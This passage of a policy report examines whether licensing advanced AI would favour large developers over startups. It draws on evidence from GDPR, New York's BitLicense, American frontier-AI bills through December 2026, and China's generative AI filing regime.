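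Demirer and colleagues also cite surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large companies spent about 41 times as much, so the cost is not purely fixed. But a large company with hundreds of times the revenue of a smaller one would still spend a smaller share of its revenue on compliance.

### Investment in young companies

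*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. In these deals, investors buy a share of a young company. The data run from January 2014 to April 2019, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). After enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26% relative to American deals. For companies up to three years old, the decline was 30%.

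*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) estimates that first investments also fell, by 17.8%, which implies that fewer companies got started with outside money. These comparisons may overstate Europe's loss. If an investor chose a company in Boston over one in Berlin, the European total fell and the American total rose, and both changes widened the gap.

A later working paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that uncertainty was part of the problem. It found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in American companies. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. A local investor may find it easier to judge whether a startup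 complies with an unclear law.

The small increase in running costs that Demirer and colleagues found would not explain such a large fall in investment. The law's vagueness probably contributed, just as unclear rules hurt the first makers of new medical devices. But neither investment study measures whether established companies gained from the startups' loss of investment.

### Effects that faded and effects that grew

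The table compares early and later changes. The vendor figures are from Johnson and colleagues, and the visit figures are from *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024), which covers 6,387 websites.

| Measure | Early change | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% after 1 week | About 0% after 27 weeks |
| HHI, all vendors | +17% after 1 week | +1% after 27 weeks |
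| HHI, advertising vendors | +25% after 1 week | +6% after 27 weeks |
| Weekly visits to websites | −5% after 3 months | −10% after 18 months |

By the end of 2018, websites had resumed only a third of the vendor connections they broke in the first week. Most of the recovery in the number of vendors came from websites that started using other existing vendors.

Weak enforcement may explain part of the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. When that authority set an enforcement deadline in spring 2021, websites again dropped vendors and concentration rose again. If weak enforcement made the effect fade, the effect of a strictly enforced AI license might last longer.

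The American investors' retreat also eased over time, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a summary of the 2025 study. But the loss of website visits grew as enforcement increased. It was concentrated among the smallest sites and those that people visit for pleasure, though nearly a quarter of all the sites eventually gained visits.

### What a BitLicense required

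New York introduced its license after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost an estimated $560 million of its customers' bitcoins. The state's Department of Financial Services completed the rules in June 2015. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2018), the rules prohibit anyone without a license from doing virtual currency business in New York or with its residents. A licensed company must have enough capital and adequate systems against fraud, money laundering and cyberattacks.

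Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016) describes an application that could run to 500 pages, including compliance manuals and executives' fingerprints. Officials then asked for more detail about the company's business and owners. The fee was $5,000, but preparing the application cost much more. *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015) reports that the exchange Coinsetter spent nearly $50,000 and that another exchange, Bitstamp, put its cost at about $100,000. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and nobody appears to have surveyed the other applicants.

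Companies already operating in New York had until August 2015 to apply, and most could keep operating while they waited. Companies that arrived later needed a license before they could start. The wait for a license therefore gave existing companies time without new competitors, even though the requirements were the same for everyone.

### How many companies got a license

The department had received 25 applications by September 22, 2015, when it granted the first license, according to Orrick's *NYDFS Approves Virtual Currency Firm’s Application* (2015), a law firm's report. In October 2016 a department spokesman gave Reuters these figures:

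- 2 licenses granted
- 15 applications pending
- 4 applications withdrawn
- 4 applications denied

The total is again 25, so few if any new companies seem to have applied in the intervening year. The department had also given two virtual currency companies trust charters, under which it treats them more like banks.

By May 2018, nearly three years after the rules took effect, only five companies had a BitLicense: Circle, Ripple, Coinbase, bitFlyer and Genesis Global Trading. Genesis had waited since August 2015, although it was already a registered securities dealer (Fortune, 2018). Approvals then came much faster, and Bitstamp received the 19th license in April 2019, according to CoinDesk. That count may include trust charters, in which case the increase was somewhat smaller.

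Staff departures were a major reason for the early delay. Benjamin Lawsky, who led the department when it wrote the rules, left just after they took effect, and several senior staff who understood the license soon followed. Washington State had licensed seven virtual currency companies since 2013 under its existing money transfer law by the time New York had licensed two. Reuters does not report how many companies applied in Washington or how closely officials examined them, so the comparison shows only that another kind of license could produce more approvals.

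### Which companies left New York

ShapeShift, a currency exchange service, stopped serving New Yorkers within days of the license's introduction. Around the August deadline, Roberts counted ten more companies that had left, including Bitfinex, Kraken, Poloniex, LocalBitcoins, Paxful and GoCoin. GoCoin's chief executive later called the license too burdensome, especially for smaller companies. In 2016 Marco Santori, a lawyer who advised the industry, said at least 15 companies were avoiding the state.

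Most of the best-funded companies stayed, among them Coinbase, Circle and itBit. This fits the critics' argument, but size does not fully explain which companies left. Bitfinex and Kraken left although they were significant exchanges, and Kraken said the cost exceeded what it could earn from New Yorkers. Some of the companies that left objected to the regulation on principle. ShapeShift's chief executive also objected to collecting customers' private information, which could attract hackers.

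These lists omit startups that never opened in New York because of the license. They also omit changes in prices and market shares, so they cannot show how much the license concentrated the market.

### Conditional licenses

In 2020, after a review of its rules, the department began offering conditional licenses to companies that did not yet meet every requirement. A newcomer could start operating sooner if it worked with a company that already had a license or charter. The established company could provide compliance systems, staff or other support while the newcomer worked toward a full license.

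The first conditional license went to PayPal, which worked with Paxos, formerly itBit. PayPal was new to virtual currency but already one of the world's largest payment companies. A conditional license shortens the wait, but it makes a newcomer depend on a possible competitor. A similar rule for AI could let a startup release a model under a leading lab's supervision, but the lab might demand a share of the profits or access to the startup's plans.

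### How far the comparisons apply to AI

GDPR covers more than 20 million companies, while a license for frontier models might cover a few dozen developers. The losses among small apps and startups are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a license with a high coverage threshold. They would be more relevant if regulators lowered the threshold, or if every business that built a product on someone else's model also needed a license.

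The evidence on vendors suggests that customers who are liable for an AI system's mistakes might choose a famous developer even if a startup complies with every rule. A license could weaken this preference if customers took it as evidence of quality. Coinsetter's chief executive thought a BitLicense might help customers feel safer. Neither case provides data on whether a license has that effect.

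GDPR also provides little evidence about the effects of waiting for approval, since companies did not need permission to operate. But Genesis waited about 33 months for its BitLicense. At the 13-fold annual decline that Roodman and Bye estimated, the price of an AI capability would fall by more than 99.9% in that time, and a newcomer that waited that long would have nothing worth selling. New York's experience suggests that the number of trained officials may matter as much as the wording of the rules, and governments have few AI experts.

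New York is one state, so a company could give up its customers there and keep those in the rest of the country. A national AI license would be harder to avoid. Fewer developers would choose to leave the market, but those that could not get a license would lose all their American customers.

The BitLicense figures also do not distinguish companies that deserved to be kept out from those that found the process too hard. In April 2019 the department rejected the exchange Bittrex, partly because its measures against money laundering were inadequate. According to Orrick, the department also wrote in its rejection letter that Bittrex had failed to demonstrate "responsibility, financial and business experience." Regulators have good reason to ask for experience from companies that hold other people's money, but startups have had little chance to acquire it.

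## American proposals to license advanced AI

The best-known proposal for an American AI license came from an AI company, unlike the BitLicense, which New York's regulators imposed on virtual currency companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented it to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University.

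Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him on "licensing or registration requirements", together with internal and external tests before release. Tom Wheeler's *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) quotes his call for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses.

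Licensing and registration would affect a small developer differently, because registration does not involve a wait. Altman gave no figure for the threshold. A fixed capability threshold covers more developers every year, because training a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, written that week, said the plan was not "ready for prime time".

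### Other early proposals

Nine days later, Microsoft published a policy blueprint that proposed licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers that run them. As one of the largest cloud providers, Microsoft would have needed such licenses itself, but so would any smaller cloud company that wanted to host advanced models.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that would let officials see what developers were building, and some means of enforcement. The options for enforcement included requiring a license to deploy frontier models and letting a regulator penalize companies that broke the standards.

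Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a much broader framework in September 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office would require licenses for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents, and an independent body could audit applicants.

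The framework's second category has no size limit, so a company with ten employees that made facial recognition software would have needed a license. GPT-4 is also an outdated benchmark, and a rule that still used it would now reach many developers far from the frontier. The critics' concern about small companies applies more to this framework than to most of the later bills.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, tried to avoid that problem in a 2024 model bill. The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, partly by training compute, and reserved the heaviest duties for the top tiers. Makers of narrow tools, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection software, could use a short form to claim an exemption. They would still have to know about the law and decide whether their products qualified.

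### Bills that would block a release

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing program in the Department of Energy for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, even as an open-source release.

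This is slightly weaker than a license, because lawful release requires taking part in the tests but not passing them. But the penalty is severe, at no less than $1 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could pay that for a year and lose 3.65% of its revenue, while one with $10 million would lose a year's revenue in ten days. The largest GDPR fines, by contrast, are 4% of revenue, so they scale with the company.

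Under the bill, an agency could not lower the compute threshold on its own, a safeguard that most compute thresholds lack. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. The secretary would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", in case the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise.

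A year later, senators were negotiating a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would apply only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them.

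Under a power to block, unlike a license, a developer can go ahead unless an official objects, so an understaffed agency harms the developer less. Companies that feared a block might still wait for an informal signal, which would be de facto licensing. The right to sue may also be of little use to a company with one product. At the 13-fold annual decline that Roodman and Bye estimated, the price of a capability would fall about 92% during a year-long court case.

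### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these proposals. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

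After the election, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks these two as the most comprehensive AI bills so far and counts a revised FRONTIER Act as a third serious one.

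| Proposal | Who would test the model | When release would be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy | If the developer does not take part in testing |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Still in dispute | If the government blocks the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | If the Commerce secretary blocks the model |
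| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Until the government approves the model |

Of these four, only the MONITOR Act would clearly create a license. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, federal officials could require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the inputs to their development, may grow. Such limits could keep smaller developers from catching up. If a newcomer has a tenth of the leader's computing power and both double it every year, the most the limits allow, the newcomer will still have a tenth as much after ten years. Regulators could avoid this by letting companies behind the frontier grow faster, or by limiting only those at the frontier.

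All the current bills have little time left to pass, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027. A frontier AI bill that Mitt Romney introduced in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024, lapsed two weeks later. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three new bills with a Republican sponsor. Most of that act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

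### The critics

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an early and influential reply to Altman, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue first that malicious developers, the people a license most needs to stop, could ignore it. A government could monitor data centers for unlicensed training, but as training became cheaper it would have to monitor ever smaller customers. Licensing would therefore delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

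Kapoor and Narayanan's second argument is that licensing could reduce competition. If only a handful of companies could lawfully build the best models, those companies would gain power over customers and policy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that concentration to worsen several AI risks, and they would prefer a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and test advanced models.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer is, because its effects depend on how people use it. In his view, strict control over development would give a few companies and governments full access to powerful models and everyone else a limited version. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses instead.

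Free-market groups reach a similar conclusion from a broader principle. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, for example, objects to making innovators ask permission at all, and would rather apply existing law when harm occurs. His objection would apply even if a license cost small and large companies the same share of their revenue.

Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The agency oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In the Brookings commentary, Wheeler writes that this system kept out competitors, enriched the companies that held licenses and gave them political power, which they used to weaken their obligations, such as broadcasters' duty to promote a diversity of voices.

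The comparison with spectrum licensing is weaker on competition than on obligations. Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a spectrum license must exclude someone. An AI license could go to every developer that met the standard. Wheeler acknowledges that AI models are not scarce in the way airwaves are, but treats this as another problem for licensing, because people can use free open-source models much as pirate radio stations use a cheap transmitter.

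These objections partly weaken each other. If free models outside the license are good enough for most purposes, licensed companies will have trouble charging monopoly prices. If the license covers those models too, it burdens small developers much more but is also harder to avoid. Critics can show that a narrow license would be easy to avoid and that a broad one would concentrate the market, but a single license is unlikely to have both faults in full.

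Wheeler calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because it includes safety standards and an expert agency to enforce them. His model is the FCC's certification of electronic devices. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, for example, had to meet the agency's limits on radio interference, but the rules did not prescribe its design. Wheeler would apply AI standards to every provider, large or small. That would avoid giving a few companies a privileged status, but small developers could still face fixed costs in meeting the standards.

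### The reply that only rich companies would need a license

Supporters of federal oversight answer that the rules would spare small developers. One endorsement of the FRONTIER Act, in Capitol Releases, praises its focus on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier" and says it leaves everyone else alone. Supporters of any license with a high threshold could make the same argument.

Training a model that reached the 2025 bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost far more than training Falcon, a leading open-source language model of 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Falcon's developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. At the lowest rental price they give, $1.44 an hour per chip, this would cost about $800,000. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second of the kind used in training, so Falcon took no more than 6.2 × 10²³ operations. Reaching 10²⁶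 would take at least 160 times as much computing, or about $130 million at the same price. If a license application cost $2 million, it would add about 1.5% to the computing cost.

For a developer that can spend $130 million on one training run, delay is a bigger threat than the cost of applying for a license. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the cost of reaching 10²⁶ operations has fallen since 2023 and will probably keep falling, but it is still far more than most universities and small startups could afford.

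The reply becomes weaker over time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that cost $130 million to train would cost about $3 million seven years later. If better algorithms accounted for most of the saving, the later model would also need far fewer operations. It would then fall below the compute threshold and need no license, despite being as capable as a model that once needed one.

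Congress could measure capability instead, as Altman suggested. Any developer with $3 million to build the cheaper model would then need a license. A licensing law probably could not both exempt small developers and cover every dangerous model for long, unless society had found other defenses against a given capability by the time it became cheap. The threshold could then safely rise.

### Did companies want a license to keep out rivals?

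Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the lobbying for a licensing regime "can be seen as regulatory capture". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, quotes the economist George Stigler's older view that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. It adds that the risk of capture doesn't make all regulation futile or malign.

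If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep out rivals, it would be expected to have supported later bills to create a license, but its record is mixed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* confirms that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill for the most expensive models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, according to Fortune (2025).

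*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also helped to form a political fund in 2025 that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". The tone changed again in 2026. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) welcomed the fact that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Hashim and colleagues report that by early December Altman and Brockman had called for standards to keep people in control of AI.

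Other large companies never wanted licensing and proposed different rules. IBM argued in 2023 that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI and not create a licensing regime. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged Congress in 2025 to require developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update.

This record does not look like a steady campaign for a protective license. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is weak evidence against capture, though, because the bill exempted small developers. It would have raised OpenAI's costs without doing much to keep out new rivals, so a company that cared only about profit would have opposed it too. A better explanation for the whole record may be that companies found it easier to support regulation in general than to accept a specific duty. Political conditions also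 changed between 2023 and 2025, as CSIS notes, and OpenAI's position changed with them.

A bill's details are a better guide to who would gain than a company's general support. A federal law that overrides state laws can save a national company money even if the federal rule is strict. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have overridden state laws, but none of the three December bills would override stronger ones. Industry has also resisted particular duties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports pushback against the audits in an earlier House draft.

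Schiff's article proposes a rule that might favor the leading labs. Schiff liked the suggestion that independent monitors work inside AI companies, and wanted to require every company to have them. As in the earlier example of an incumbent that already complies with a costly rule, a lab that had already let monitors in would have little more to do, while a newcomer would have to find them, pay them and give them secure access. The requirement could also be a good safety measure.

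### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Birhane and colleagues presented the largest catalog of capture in AI policy at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture, including lobbying, private meetings, industry-written standards and former officials who take company jobs, then counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

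Of the articles, 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three AI summits and the European negotiations on an AI law, between October 2023 and March 2025. The researchers found at least one mechanism in 64 of these. The other 25 came from a collection of articles that researchers had selected for being about regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of these hand-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports.

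The count also depends on a broad definition and difficult judgments. The mechanisms include ignoring copyright or privacy law, sponsoring events and promoting AI without evidence, none of which requires an official to change a rule. Two researchers labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled the final labels through discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms changed any regulation.

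Their evidence on companies' arguments bears more directly on licensing. The most common narrative, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The second most common, in 15, was that rules are unnecessary or excessive red tape. Both are arguments for fewer rules, so they fit a company that wants to avoid oversight much better than one that hopes a license will protect it. However, a company could also use them to weaken a license it had once requested.

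*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, reached a similar result from interviews with 17 policy experts. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation or an emphasis on the wrong goals. They most often described influence through agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials consider.

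Companies could still influence the requirements for an AI license after Congress passed a licensing law. American agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before they finish it. A 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules, while other commenters had little effect. An AI licensing agency would have to set its tests, forms and deadlines through the same process, and those details determine how much an application costs a newcomer.

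### When a company gains from a good rule

Suppose a license lets a leading AI company raise its prices. Customers lose $500 million a year, the company gains $200 million, and the remaining $300 million is a loss to society. Suppose also that the license reduces the yearly chance of an accident costing $1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 billion a year on average, so the license is worth having.

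If the license reduced the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be $100 million and the license would do more harm than good. The company gains $200 million in both cases, so Congress can't use the company's profit or its enthusiasm for the rule to judge whether the license is worthwhile. A company's opposition isn't a reliable guide either, since a firm may fight a useful rule because it is expensive.

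The $200 million does give Congress reason to get its estimate of the risk from someone other than the company, and to look for a cheaper rule with the same effect on safety. For example, if several outside laboratories could run the required tests for a newcomer, customers might lose much less than $500 million, and the chance of an accident could fall just as far.

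## Government permission before release in China and India

Since 2023, Chinese companies have in practice needed government permission before offering chatbots, image generators and most other generative AI to the public. American lawmakers are still debating such a requirement. China's system is the closest thing to a working AI license, and it has no size threshold, so a startup with ten employees faces the same kind of review as Alibaba. India announced a permission requirement in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

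### A filing that works like a license

The Chinese rules took effect on August 15, 2023. According to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services offered through a programming interface (API). Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt while they only develop generative AI or use it internally. The rules do not require permission to train a model.

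If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must assess its security and file its algorithm with the government. *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, a 2023 post by L-squared on the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a law firm's experience that letting users comment or publish could be enough to meet that description. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service.

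China's filing requirement is formally a registration. It comes from a 2022 rule that gave companies ten working days after launch to register recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos a user sees. In practice, officials are stricter with generative AI. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, another ChinaTalk post, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that officials test public-facing models before launch and can keep them offline until their answers are acceptable.

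Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who said lawyers had observed that many companies only had to register their assessments with local officials. It also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who thought regulators were running something closer to a licensing regime. The confusion arises partly because there are two procedures. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality, while the newer filing for generative models is de facto licensing.

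### From self-assessment to approval

A company usually completes the older algorithm filing first. It then tests its own model and prepares a security report, a service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions.

The current requirements are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. It requires at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 blocked keywords, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. The standard names 31 safety risks and limits contaminated training data to 5%. A company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model that refuses everything would not pass. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that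 a model must give the "correct" answer to at least 90% of the sensitive questions.

The company next gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The national office also reviews the application. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always try again, but some may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC publishes its approvals but not its refusals, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

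Tech Jack Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time there from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Their figure may leave out the months that a company spends preparing its documents, and provinces with fewer AI companies may not offer the same help.

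In the latest official count, 1,245 services had completed the full filing by October 31, 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, November 20, 2026). The table combines that total with yearly figures from *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026).

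| Period | Services that completed the full filing |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 |
| 2025 | 446 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 |

The count is of services, and one company can have several. Still, the contrast with New York's BitLicense is large, since New York granted five licenses in nearly three years. Sheehan credits practice for part of the improvement. Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and they learned the subject through years of writing tests and reading results. In New York, the officials who understood the license left soon after it began.

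### The lighter route for apps

A company that builds a product on someone else's approved model can avoid most of this by registering with the provincial regulator. It submits fewer documents and relies on the model's existing approval. By October 31, 2026, 955 applications had taken this route, 224 of which had finished in the previous two months, compared with 133 full filings. Tech Jack Solutions puts the wait at two to three months, so what the government calls registration involves more than notifying the regulator.

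The company must call the approved model directly. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, by a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, gives examples such as a customer-service chatbot, a translation tool or an assistant in a car. A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model, or runs one on its own servers, needs the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*

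This division of labor is sensible because officials have already tested the underlying model. It also gives a small company a reason to rent a model it might otherwise have adapted and run itself. New York's conditional license created a similar dependence on an established company. The dependence is milder in China because a startup can choose among many approved suppliers, which limits what any one of them can charge.

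### Startups among the first approvals

The first eight approvals came on August 30, 2023, two weeks after the rules took effect, and three went to startups. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* lists the startups Zhipu AI, Baichuan and MiniMax alongside the search company Baidu, TikTok's parent company ByteDance, the AI company SenseTime and two research institutes. Baichuan was only a few months old. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, were not on the list.

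So officials did not simply approve the biggest companies first, but the startups they approved did have money and connections. MiniMax had just raised more than $250 million at a valuation above $1.2 billion, Zhipu had grown out of a Tsinghua University research group, and Baichuan's founder had already founded another technology company, Sogou. Their approval is weak evidence of how a developer with a few employees and no famous backers would fare.

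L-squared examined lists of AI algorithms that had completed the older filing in June and August 2023 to see whether company size mattered. Large companies made up 40%, more than any other size group, and L-squared took this as early evidence that the system favored companies with big compliance teams. The inference is weak because L-squared did not compare the lists with the mix of companies that had applied or were building such products, and large companies may have had more products ready.

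Later data show many more companies entering the market. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* counts 3,739 registered tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025, or fewer than two per company. Most of these tools must have passed only the easier algorithm filing, because the CAC had approved just 302 services under the full filing by the end of 2024. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Most of them probably build on other companies' models.

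### What smaller companies say about cost and delay

Complaints about China's filing process are mostly about confusion over the requirements. An employee handling a Beijing software company's filing told L-squared in 2023 that regulators were still not clear about what they wanted. A news article from the same period put the wait at two to three months and mentioned an employee who talked to regulators almost three times a week. One consultant advertised help with the paperwork using a comic sketch about a despairing developer. Vague requirements also slowed the first makers of new medical devices in the United States. The FDA later published more detailed guidance, and so did Chinese officials.

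Sheehan reports that some companies gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses, but does not say how many or how large they were. Others paid for help, and L-squared expected most small companies to buy content filters from large companies such as Baidu or Tencent, because a reliable filter is hard to build. A draft standard of October 2023 also barred companies from building public services on models that had not passed Chinese registration. That ruled out most foreign models, which were better at the time, and a small company could not afford to train its own replacement.

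None of these accounts includes a figure for the cost of compliance, and no survey has compared small developers with large ones. Even well-funded companies notice the burden. When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of following half a dozen or more sets of AI rules, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026).

Delay may hurt a Chinese startup less than the falling price of AI suggests. At the 13-fold annual decline that Roodman and Bye estimated, the price of a given capability falls 35% in two months and 57% in four. But the startup's domestic competitors also have to wait, and foreign developers seldom apply, so few rivals can take its customers in the meantime. A company can also launch abroad first, as Bit Wise points out. An American license would not protect small developers from rivals in this way if their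 customers could still use foreign models during the wait.

### How newer companies came to lead in open-weight models

DeepSeek, a little-known startup connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released models around the start of 2025 that rivaled the best American ones. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and Zhipu are also young companies that publish leading open-weight models. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues with authors from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, counted the organizations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the platform since the start of 2025. It found 27, of which 15 were Chinese and 4 were American. The count leaves out American labs that keep their largest models private, so it measures how many organizations publish large models openly, not overall capability.

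China's permission requirement did not leave its market to a few incumbents, partly because of how the rules are written. They apply when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, so a lab can spend a year developing a model before it deals with a regulator. They also do not mention publishing a model's weights. If China had required a license to train models or publish weights, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have needed permission much earlier.

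Money also mattered, because a developer backed by a hedge fund can survive a few months without sales. *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that Moonshot raised $500 million in December 2025 and that Zhipu and MiniMax would list their shares the following month. Sheehan argues that capital, researchers and computing power affect a country's AI industry far more than regulation does. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and its technology companies have strong engineering teams. American companies attribute much of the Chinese models' performance to distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, but Jernite and colleagues think those companies' own figures show too little access to account for it.

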